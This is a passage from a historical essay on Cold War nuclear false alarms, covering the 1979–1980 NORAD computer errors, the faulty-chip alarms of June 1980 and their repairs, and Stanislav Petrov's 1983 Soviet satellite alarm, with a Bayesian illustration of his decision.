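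The June alarm fits the hour much better. A White House memorandum by Odom places its threat assessment conference in the early morning, and he remarked afterward, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". SAC's crews also started their engines that night, which matches Brzezinski's question about the planes. The figure of 2,200 may also point to June, because the faulty chip behind that alarm put the digit 2 in place of zeros. The match is imperfect, since the faulty messages had only three digits for the number of missiles, and the chip would not explain the figure of 250.

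A third night alarm, at Mount Hebo on 3 October, may have influenced Brzezinski's memory. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski about Odom's own call at four that morning. He wrote that the White House switchboard "could have put you and the President on the line instantly", so nobody had woken Brzezinski, but Brzezinski did read Odom's vivid account of the call.

The calls to Brzezinski more likely took place on 3 June 1980, and the detail about the tapes probably came from the November alarm. The account rests on Brzezinski's memory as Gates retold it 16 years later. Odom's memorandum of 6 June 1980 mentions the conference three days earlier but no calls to Brzezinski. The story is therefore weak evidence of how close the United States came to retaliating on either date.

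### Brezhnev's protest

The November alarm soon reached the newspapers, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private protest. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) recorded in his evening report for 13 November that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had delivered it that day. Some later notes date the delivery to 14 November.

Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was particularly disturbed by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had known of the alarm at the time, and wrote that the world could come to the edge of a precipice without its leaders' knowledge. He also observed that even if a computer had failed, people had made the decisions that followed.

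American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's protest was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. NATO ministers were to decide in December on new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS had already taken the same line as Brezhnev. This is good evidence that Moscow meant to exploit the alarm, though the danger may also have frightened Soviet leaders.

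Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev's concern was reasonable. In a memorandum of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not worry if a similar Soviet false alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air. He wrote that such alarms were not rare and that "a complacency" about handling them disturbed him. The PARCS error of June 1978 supports his view. Shulman also noticed that the procedures did not provide for telling the secretary of state about an all-out attack. He found the Pentagon's draft reply "snotty" and proposed one that called Brezhnev's concern understandable and agreed that such errors should not happen.

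Vance approved the harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the question. On 4 December, a State Department official below the rank of assistant secretary gave the reply to a Soviet diplomat. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. But Carter's note on Brown's report shows that he agreed with Brezhnev on the point that had disturbed Brezhnev most. The Soviet government answered later that month that it had not wanted a polemic and that its concern had been "profound and natural".

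Brown told Carter that the system had allowed human judgment to override a computer's mistake, and that its basic design was sound. The first claim is well supported, because officers rejected the false display within minutes. Shulman worried that repeated success of this kind would make officials too comfortable with the alarms.

### A separate site for testing

Brown also told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". In future, nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. This rule works only if people follow it every time, and it does not cover simulated data from elsewhere in the network.

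Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, during a simulation at a new PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast, a computer misclassified a simulated target as real and sent the result to NORAD. The 6 March error came from the wrongly set switch at the Australian ground station. Staff recognized both errors at once, and no forces reacted. For the 6 March test, staff had notified all participants 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone line open among the users. These precautions ensured that officers recognized the test data when it entered the system.

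The more lasting repair was a copy of the 427M outside the mountain, where programmers could write software and test it under heavy loads without touching the live system. NORAD built it in Colorado Springs for $16 million, at most a fifth of the 427M's cost overrun, and leased the computers from Honeywell. According to a White House fact sheet of June 1980, published by the National Security Archive, testing was still moving to a separate computer seven months after the alarm.

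GAO concluded in 1981 that this type of false alarm should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested software on the live system. That conclusion is reasonable for software under development. Moving testing off the live system also blocked the route the data had taken in November, although NORAD had never been able to reproduce the failure.

The copy could not replace every test, however. To check whether a warning would travel correctly from a satellite station in Australia to SAC, staff still had to send simulated data through the real stations and lines, as they had on 6 March. A separate site also could not protect the live computers from worn-out parts. In June 1980, a chip failed in the machine that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts, and false missile warnings appeared on their screens again.

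## The faulty chip alarms of June 1980

The faulty chip was in a communications multiplexer, a minicomputer that formatted NORAD's finished warning data as messages and sent them to SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate command post at Fort Ritchie and Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. The multiplexer did no analysis, but its faulty messages caused false attack warnings on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. SAC's bomber crews started their engines on 3 and 6 June.

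### A line test in the form of an attack

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. Hart and Goldwater found that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles.

The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. In the National Security Archive's example, a missile count of 000 could become 002 or 200. The 2s appeared at random in different parts of the message and in messages to different command posts, so SAC could receive an attack warning while the Pentagon received zeros. SAC's screen also showed a count of 2020, so some counts must have had at least four digits. The figure of 2,200 missiles in Brzezinski's story was therefore possible in June.

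The chip was a 74175, a common type that stores four binary digits. In the usual binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong digit turns a 0 into a 2. This would explain most of the false counts. But Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the alarms in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that the counts of 9000 on 28 May and 6 on 6 June do not fit this explanation, because 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110, and each differs from 0 in two digits.

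Investigators never fully proved that the chip was to blame. Ford Aerospace concluded that it was, and several laboratories ruled out the tarnish on its pins as a cause. But in July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that NORAD had tested the chip and could not make it fail again. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside this statement. Intermittent faults often do not recur in testing, and according to NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), all three alarms occurred with the same computer configuration. The chip remains the most likely cause, but the odd counts suggest that it failed in more than one way or that something else was also wrong.

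NORAD's officers could not see the false counts because their screen received its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, and nothing at NORAD displayed the outgoing messages. They could therefore truthfully say that they saw no attack while other command posts were looking at a warning from NORAD.

The format of the test message mattered more than the chip, since any large computer system will eventually have a chip fail. If the test messages had contained no missile counts, the same fault would have produced a garbled test message instead of a report of 200 missiles. Podvig observes that the continuous test was a clever way to monitor the lines but also created a new point of failure. GAO blamed the lack of software checks on outgoing warnings. Such checks could have stopped a corrupted message before it left the mountain.

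### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

In the first alarm, on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9000 for about as long. Nobody called a conference or alerted any forces. NORAD began a technical investigation, but the same equipment was still in use six days later.

The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Podvig reconstructed its timeline from the Senate report, Budura's chronology and Brown's first report to Carter (the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Times are in Eastern Daylight Time.

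| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews probably receive the order to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 SLBMs |
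| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

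The report of 2,020 ICBMs supposedly came from the BMEWS radars, whose data reached SAC only through NORAD. But if the attack had been real, SAC's direct satellite feed should have shown the launches long before the radars detected the missiles.

Shortly after the first conference began, the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs that had all "already impacted". Officers there could tell that no such attack had taken place, but the conference continued for about ten more minutes and then escalated to the next level. At 2:53, Atlantic Command mistakenly reported signs of submarine missiles. Neither Budura nor Podvig explains where that report came from.

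The president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for takeoff, but the senior watch officer told its crew to hold. The Pacific aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

The sources disagree about several details. Only Hart and Goldwater mention a telephone call from SAC to NORAD right after the first display. They also say the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In Podvig's timeline, it left three minutes before the formal statement, although NORAD had already called the information false by then. Budura puts the first threat display at 5:25, which is an hour off if he was using Greenwich time, but his minutes nearly match Hart and Goldwater's.

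The length of the alarm is also in dispute. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a memorandum to the secretary of state, Bartholomew (1980) wrote that each of the June alarms lasted about three minutes. He may have been counting only the time until officers recognized the error, which Brown put at two to three minutes. The New York Times reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had been informed, but the Pentagon's internal fact sheet mentions neither step.

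### The fault returns on 6 June

Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had put the missiles on the display. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, replied that the systems were connected but had apparently behaved differently. The Pentagon could not yet answer the second question. Brzezinski added that the Defense Department was disturbed enough by what remained unexplained about this alarm and earlier ones to set up a panel of experts under William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, to review the whole system.

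Meanwhile, the command posts set up a permanent secure telephone line, called Voice Tell, so that officers could override a false display at once. NORAD also installed software to recognize the error if it recurred. Then it returned its computers to the configuration of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find the faulty part. The separate test site NORAD was building after the November alarm would not begin operating until late September, so the engineers had to look for the fault on the live missile-warning system.

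On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2020. The new software did not immediately identify the error. Two minutes later, SAC again sent crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon called a missile display conference.

This time, three and a half minutes after the first display, NORAD formally stated that there was no attack. The conference ended half a minute later without moving up a level, and the president's emergency aircraft did not move. False counts kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC kept its alert in force for 17 minutes, until three minutes after the false counts stopped.

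Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD had reproduced the error. Podvig is more cautious, because the fault might have recurred that afternoon without the engineers causing it. In either case, NORAD knew it was running the suspect configuration, and SAC could have asked about it over an open telephone line.

### Why officers disbelieved the display

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop logically, and the command posts were seeing different data.

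The strongest evidence of a false alarm was that the sensors showed no attack. Brown told Carter that officers could see the sensor reports on the same boards as the computer's output, so they suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The direct feeds did not pass through the multiplexer, so its fault could not affect them. If the feeds had passed through it, the alarm would have been much harder to dismiss, because one failed part would have defeated several supposedly independent safeguards at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

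The other two reasons depended on luck, because the chip happened to fail at random. The missile count jumped from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds, vanished, and returned as 2020 missiles of another type. A real attack might grow quickly, but it would not follow that pattern. The screens also disagreed, with SAC's showing hundreds of missiles while the Pentagon's showed none for the first 12 minutes. If the chip had inserted a 2 in the same place in every message, all three posts would have seen the same plausible number.

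The November alarm had been closer to that case. The simulated attack followed a realistic script and appeared at all four posts, so officers could tell it was false only by checking the sensors. The same check worked in both alarms, which is good evidence that the direct feeds were worth their cost, but weaker evidence that the officers could have recognized a false display without them.

### Checklists and judgment

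If everyone knew within a few minutes that the data were false, it is hard to see why crews started their engines, the Pentagon called a second conference, and the alarm lasted half an hour.

SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that SAC therefore had to raise the bombers' readiness at any sign of attack, however unlikely the warning might look afterward. Starting the engines unnecessarily used some fuel, and crews often practiced the procedure anyway, but SAC could lose the bomber force if it waited for confirmation of a real attack.

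This is a reasonable argument for the alert on 3 June, but it is weaker for 6 June, because the same display had been wrong three days earlier and officers had a telephone line set up for this problem. Brown called the practice a necessary consequence of keeping bombers on the ground. But by 21 July, according to Budura, SAC was to take such steps only after NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. The old practice had therefore not been strictly necessary, although the new rule would slow the response somewhat in a real attack.

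The second conference is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called it "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous. He asks why officers who did not believe the data could not simply have ended the alarm, and he sees no good reason for either conference on 3 June or for the one on 6 June.

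Podvig is probably too strict about the missile display conferences. They were meant to let duty officers compare what they saw, and officers called them for much less than 200 missiles. His criticism of the threat assessment conference is stronger, because that call set off protective steps that had to be undone. On 3 June, NORAD reported early and repeatedly that it saw no attack, but it did not give its formal statement until five minutes after the second conference began. Everyone stood down within four minutes of that statement. On 6 June, the formal statement came quickly, and officers did not need a second conference. This difference suggests that the Pentagon's duty officer may have moved the 3 June call up a level partly to get a statement he had the authority to act on. If so, the officers' judgment was sound, but the procedure gave them no quick way to act on it.

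Hart and Goldwater were satisfied with the outcome. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". They were less comfortable with the "air of confusion" that followed once officers knew the data were wrong, and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data in the system. They thought checklists would be essential under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They also asked, but did not answer, whether training gave officers the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgment.

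Podvig is more pessimistic, arguing that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". The officers had direct evidence from satellites and radars, but still let random numbers on a screen determine what they did for half an hour. He suggests that a useful checklist would have included the option "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this". In his view, the assumptions behind a procedure matter more than the presence of a person. Planners who assume that an attack could come at any minute will write checklists that favor reacting, and officers trained on the same assumption will tend to judge the same way. The senators' worry that an enemy could plant false data before an attack might make this worse, because officers who have been told of that possibility will find it harder to dismiss a strange display.

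Podvig's account of how the alarms were handled is more convincing. The officers judged the alarms correctly within minutes, but this had little effect on the steps their procedures required. The claim that people prevented an irrevocable reaction also needs qualifying, because the checklists called only for reversible steps and nobody on either day had to refuse an order to fire. The June alarms therefore show that officers could recognize a false display, but not whether they would have stopped following a checklist if its next step had been dangerous.

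Bartholomew reassured Secretary of State Edmund Muskie that the computer was only a burglar alarm and had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. That was true, but the false alarms had led bombers to start their engines, which the Soviet Union might have noticed. When Ambassador Dobrynin asked about the alarms on 16 June, Muskie told him that human judgment stood between a false signal and any danger of war.

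### Repairs

After the 6 June alarm, NORAD first switched from the faulty part of the system to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. All the command posts then received the same information, but NORAD's officers lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail. NORAD was still using the backup in late July while it checked the permanent repairs.

Hart and Goldwater list four main changes:

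- NORAD added programs that follow each message through its preparation and check that the output matches the input.
- A new display at NORAD showed officers what the system was sending to the other command posts.
- The test messages no longer contained missile counts and reported only the condition of the lines. Any message that did contain a missile count set off an alert at NORAD.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers and tankers.

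One of the new checks was a cyclic redundancy check, a common way of detecting errors in digital messages. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of the message and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if a 0 has become a 2 on the way, the two results will almost certainly differ. Because the method detects changes made after the first calculation, it would not have caught the test scenario of November 1979, when the data was already false before the system prepared it for sending.

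The comparison at SAC covers more kinds of failure, since it can reveal an error anywhere in NORAD's processing, but it depends on officers having the time and authority to make it. The Joint Chiefs' staff explained the interim procedures to the commands in a message on 12 June and a conference call the next day, according to the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alerts* (1980). GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, so a machine could no longer send one by itself.

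While searching for the fault, Air Force technicians inspected more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires and corrected errors in both the wiring and its documentation. As far as investigators could tell, none of these errors had caused the June alarms, but some might have caused later ones.

Brown told Carter on 7 June that the alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He had reassured the president the previous November by pointing to lax test procedures, but this time the equipment had failed. He was also determined to keep repeated false alarms from leading officers to ignore a real one. In July, after the repairs had begun, he sensibly warned that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert" and that the country must continue to rely on the people in the system. But he had also told Carter in June that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable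 action based on ambiguous computer data, and a handful of alarms caught in peacetime could not support that absolute claim. Sagan has argued that the same alarms might have turned out worse during a political crisis or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles.

Five years later, GAO's head, Bowsher (1985), testified to Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier alarms, and that false events "have not stopped". Bruce Blair also found that warning failures continued after 1980, although they no longer led to alert measures. If he is right, the repairs did more to contain false alarms than to prevent them.

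Some of the remaining weaknesses affected the checks officers had relied on in June. NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts did not process data identically, so they could produce different assessments from the same sensor reports. The Air Force recognized the problem in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences by 1985. Disagreement between command posts had been one of the three signs of a false alarm, but it would be a less reliable sign if the posts could also disagree about a real attack.

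Bowsher did report progress. NORAD had added a way to bypass the 427M if its communications segment failed, and Cheyenne Mountain would soon get a power supply to end the five- or six-minute blackouts that occurred when commercial power went out. But NORAD was still running the old computers, although the Joint Chiefs had released it in 1981 from the requirement to use them. Their software remained very difficult to change because the system did not separate its functions. The Defense Department, which had promised Congress in 1982 that it would replace the computers by 1987, now expected the replacements in 1992 at the earliest.

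## The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more. The warning came from Oko ("eye"), a satellite network that had entered full service only the year before. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its control center near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

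In 1979 and 1980, when a faulty computer warned of an attack, American officers could check the sensors directly and see that they showed no missiles. Petrov could not check his warning as easily, because the sensor itself had probably picked up a bright light over an American missile field.

### Why the satellites looked from the side

American satellites looked straight down on the Soviet missile fields and compared one scan with the next to tell rocket plumes from sunlight reflected off clouds, snow and water. A missile usually moves to a new square of the image in the ten seconds between scans, while a bright cloud hardly moves.

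Soviet designers tried to keep the bright background out of view. As Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), each Oko satellite watched the American missile fields from high over northern Europe, so the fields appeared near the edge of the Earth's disk. From this angle, a missile that had climbed out of the lower atmosphere stood out against black space.

The three authors also believe that the detectors admitted only a narrow band of infrared light, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in a rocket's exhaust shine brightly at these wavelengths, but the same gases in cold air absorb them. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds had to cross so much air that little of it reached the satellite. The air also hid the missile until it reached a height of at least 10 kilometers, and perhaps 30 or 40. The designers gave up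 detecting a missile during roughly the first minute of its flight in return for fewer false alarms.

This arrangement also had practical reasons. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, and one placed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory. Early Oko satellites were also too short-lived to justify the cost of launching them into that orbit. Only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002).

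The satellites followed long, elliptical orbits and circled the Earth twice a day. Each could detect missiles against the background of space for about six hours a day, when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. Four satellites were just enough to cover all 24 hours. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all.

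Podvig's list of launches and failures shows seven satellites working in September 1983. Forden and colleagues had earlier written that nine were in orbit at the time of the alarm, but the network did not reach nine until 1987. Seven satellites watching for six hours each provide 42 hours of coverage a day, so on average fewer than two were watching at any moment, and the protection against sunlight was weaker than the designers had intended.

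### Sun, clouds and Cosmos 1382

The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit. Europe was dark below it, but Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had the main American ICBM field, was still in daylight. Forden and colleagues inferred that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom, extended into space, would have met the sun just as the alarm sounded.

One explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds over Malmstrom reached the satellite's detectors. High clouds have less air above them to absorb the light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little reaches any one place. But close to the autumn equinox, when the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up, the clouds might have reflected a much stronger beam toward the satellite. As one cloud after another caught the light, the computer would have counted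 separate launches. If this is right, the grazing view that normally kept sunlight out briefly let in far more than usual.

The paper infers its explanation from the satellite's orbit and the physics of infrared light, and calls it a "guess" and "speculations". The explanation holds only if there were high clouds over Malmstrom, which the paper does not treat as established.

The mirror part of the theory also has a problem. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror would have reflected sunlight upward at the same angle, well above a satellite no more than 12 degrees over the horizon. Either the reflecting surfaces were tilted or the alignment was less exact than the article describes.

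The Soviet Union began using a geostationary satellite as a backup in 1984, which gave it a second view of the missile fields from a different angle. This has been cited as some support for the sunlight explanation. But Podvig reports that Moscow had registered positions for such satellites in 1981 and had hoped to start using them in 1982, so the backup would probably have come without the alarm. He also writes that the 1983 problem was later attributed to software that could not cope with reflected sunlight, but he refers readers to another analysis by Forden for details, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Sunlight is still the most likely cause, but its exact path is uncertain.

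### What Petrov saw and reported

Most of what is known about the night comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls a siren and a large red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

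No rule limited how long Petrov could think before reporting, but every second he took left the leadership with less time. Although his instructions were to base his decision on the computer's readings, he also looked for other evidence. A separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service. According to a case study by Chatham House, a research institute in London, poor weather prevented a visual check.

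The same case study and WGBH's *The unsung soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) report that readings from other Oko satellites matched the warning. If two satellites in different positions had each reported five launches, a reflection toward Cosmos 1382 would not be enough to explain the alarm. Neither account specifies which satellites Petrov checked or what their data showed, so this detail is too vague to overturn the sunlight theory.

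By his own account, Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned. Many accounts say instead that he kept the warning to himself, and the BBC article contains both versions.

Petrov's superiors may already have had the warning. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, states that the computers sent the alerts to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because Petrov's later account suggests that people were calling him for more information. If so, he could only have told his superiors whether to believe a warning they already had.

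Petrov made up his mind after about five minutes, according to WGBH, and then had to wait to find out if he was right. He told the BBC that after 23 minutes he knew a real strike would already have arrived.

### How good his reasons were

Petrov's main reason was the number of missiles. His training had taught him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. The warning system's planners had made the same assumption. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) states that the system's primary mission was to detect a massive attack, because the Soviet Union expected to have enough weapons left to retaliate after a small one.

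Petrov was judging American plans as well as the computer. Soviet leaders feared a strike designed to kill them before they could respond, which might need fewer missiles than an attack on the whole Soviet arsenal. Petrov also could not know, when the system reported a fifth launch, that it would not report a sixth. His argument became stronger with each minute without another reported launch.

He also distrusted the system, with good reason. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer and deputy head of the department responsible for its algorithms, and he knew that Oko had entered service before it was ready. He took regular shifts at the control center to stay familiar with how the system worked. According to Chatham House, he had also spent several weeks fixing faults in the main computer.

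This experience may explain why the computer's rating of "highest" made Petrov more suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system accepted it, and he doubted that a real launch could have passed them all so cleanly under those conditions. The rating could not account for a reflection the software did not recognize, just as the computers at Thule could not account for the moon.

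Petrov also pointed out that ground radars showed nothing. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have picked them up only minutes later. Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites, so if Petrov decided after five minutes, the radar screens would have been empty in a real attack too. Empty screens became useful evidence only later, and even then they were less conclusive for five missiles than for hundreds, because the radar network had gaps to the north and northwest.

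Petrov gave much of the credit to instinct and put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have reported the alarm as real. Bruce Blair, who met Petrov, also thought it mattered that Petrov had not been trained to accept a computer's assessment as final. Nobody can test what another officer would have done. But Petrov's knowledge of the software explains his decision better than instinct alone, since it gave him a specific reason to expect errors.

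### The decision as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much Petrov's reasons could have been worth. It describes how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an American attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. If there is an attack, the satellites detect it 99 percent of the time. If there is none, the system still raises an alarm in 1 watch out of 1,000.

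In 100 million such watches, about 1,000 would include an attack, and the system would detect 990 of these. The watches without an attack would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms, an officer who hears the siren would be facing a real attack only about 1 percent of the time, even though the system detects almost every attack and is rarely wrong on a quiet night.

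The small number of missiles makes a real attack even less likely. Suppose that only 2 percent of real attacks would appear as five missiles, compared with 90 percent of false alarms. Of the 990 detected attacks, about 20 would then match what Petrov saw on his screen, as would about 90,000 of the false alarms. The odds of a real attack fall to about 1 in 4,500.

If a better warning system raised a false alarm in only one watch in a million, the 100 million watches would produce about 100 false alarms and still 990 detected attacks.

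| Probability of a real attack | False alarm in 1 watch per 1,000 | False alarm in 1 watch per million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the alarm | About 1% | About 91% |
| After the alarm shows only five missiles | About 1 in 4,500 | About 18% |

Making the system a thousand times more reliable would prevent almost all false alarms, but the officer would have much more reason to believe any that still occurred. Petrov could have rejected a warning from the less reliable system because of its poor record alone. If the system had been more reliable, he would have needed the missile count to reject the warning, and would still have faced nearly a one-in-five chance of dismissing a real attack.

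Petrov's strongest argument, the small missile count, depends on an assumption about how a real attack would begin. If American planners had favored a small opening strike, so that 30 percent of real attacks began with five missiles, the 18 percent would rise to about 77 percent, and the count would not have been strong enough evidence of a false alarm.

Political tension changes the estimated chance of an attack in the first row, so the same alarm can justify very different levels of belief. This one came 25 days after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and during a wider war scare in Moscow. If an officer thought the chance of an attack on that watch was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, an alarm from the less reliable system would mean an attack about half the time. Taking into account that the system reported five missiles would lower this to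 about 2 percent.

Petrov's estimate of 50-50 is much higher than most of these results. To reach it with the less reliable system and the original missile figures, he would have had to believe before the siren sounded that the chance of war that night was about 1 in 23. More likely, he meant that he did not know. Few people under such pressure would multiply probabilities, and Petrov did not claim to have done so, but he did consider how often the system failed and what a real attack would look like, the two things the calculation requires.

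### The inquiry

Petrov's commander, Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, praised him at first. Investigators then asked Petrov why he had not written down the details of the alarm as it happened. He later received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, though not for his decision.

Petrov told interviewers that the investigators wanted a scapegoat so they would not have to admit that the equipment had gone into service with serious flaws. He gave a similar explanation for the lack of any official reward, saying in 2004 that if the army had decorated him, "someone would have had to take the rap", including the eminent scientists who had built the system. Petrov had a personal interest in this version, but the state had an obvious motive to protect an expensive new program. Podvig independently confirms that the program had satellite breakdowns and software problems.

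According to Forces News' *Man Who 'Saved The World' Dies At 77* (2017), the army moved Petrov to a less sensitive post and he took early retirement, although he denied being forced out. The alarm stayed secret until Votintsev disclosed it in the 1990s, and Petrov had not even told his wife.

Programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections, and the first regular geostationary satellite reached its position in May 1984. It carried the same type of infrared detector as the others, so combining them did not provide dual phenomenology, but it and the other satellites were much less likely to receive a strong reflection at the same moment. Oko sent nearly all its raw data to the ground, while American satellites discarded most of theirs in orbit. This gave Soviet engineers an advantage in making further improvements, because they could build up a detailed record of clouds, sunlight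 and other natural sources of error.

### Blair and Podvig on what would have happened

Petrov became famous as the man who saved the world. In Texas Public Radio's *Stanislav Petrov, 'The Man Who Saved The World,' Dies At 77* (2017), the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis says that Petrov's training required him to report the attack, and that if he had done so, there might have been a "great nuclear war of 1983". The second claim assumes that a confirmed warning would have led to a launch.

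Forces News quotes Blair as saying that Soviet leaders who were told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, "would make a decision to retaliate". He thought relations with the United States had become so bad that the whole Soviet system, not only Andropov or the KGB, expected an attack and was ready to respond very quickly. He described the system as nervous and prone to mistakes.

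Podvig disagrees, saying in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that "nobody would've pressed the button." In his account, the alarm went up the chain automatically, so Petrov could neither block it nor authorize a response. The command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff stood between him and the political leadership. Each had procedures for checking an alarm, and false alarms were common enough that the staff had practice handling them.

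Podvig argues that even if all three had believed the warning, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command. This would have prepared the system to transmit a launch order without giving one. The order itself could have come only after nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.

Chatham House also describes the Soviet posture as launch under attack rather than launch on warning. Unlike the Pentagon's option of the same name, this meant firing after the first explosions, while some missiles were still intact. If the Soviet Union followed this practice, Petrov's false alarm would not have led to a launch even if he had reported it as a real attack, because nothing exploded.

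Podvig points out that Soviet satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines and that Soviet radars had gaps. A country that meant to fire on warning would have needed better coverage. Soviet planners also expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before any nuclear war. They could disperse and protect their forces during that time, so they had less need to launch within minutes. The Perimeter system, then under development, would reduce that need further. An attack by five missiles would have put even less pressure on the leadership to fire early, because nearly all the Soviet arsenal would have survived.

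Blair was describing how frightened leaders would behave, so his argument does not depend on official doctrine. A doctrine of waiting would not have physically prevented them from launching sooner. Podvig himself writes that both countries had the technical ability to launch within minutes. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had earlier said it was unclear what arrangements for authorizing a launch were in place in 1983.

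Podvig's view is nevertheless more convincing for this alarm. Blair's prediction assumes that leaders have already been told an attack is under way, but a report of five missiles from one new satellite system would have had to pass several reviews before reaching them as a warning of attack. The radars could also have contradicted it within about 15 minutes. Leaders would have retaliated only if all these checks had failed and they had then abandoned the practice of waiting for detonations.

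Petrov's report still made it easier for the next officers in the chain of command to dismiss the alarm. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but the person who knew its software best told them not to believe it. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have had to overrule both the computer and its operator. A preliminary command would then have been more likely, and it would have brought Soviet forces one step closer to launch when their leaders already feared an American attack.

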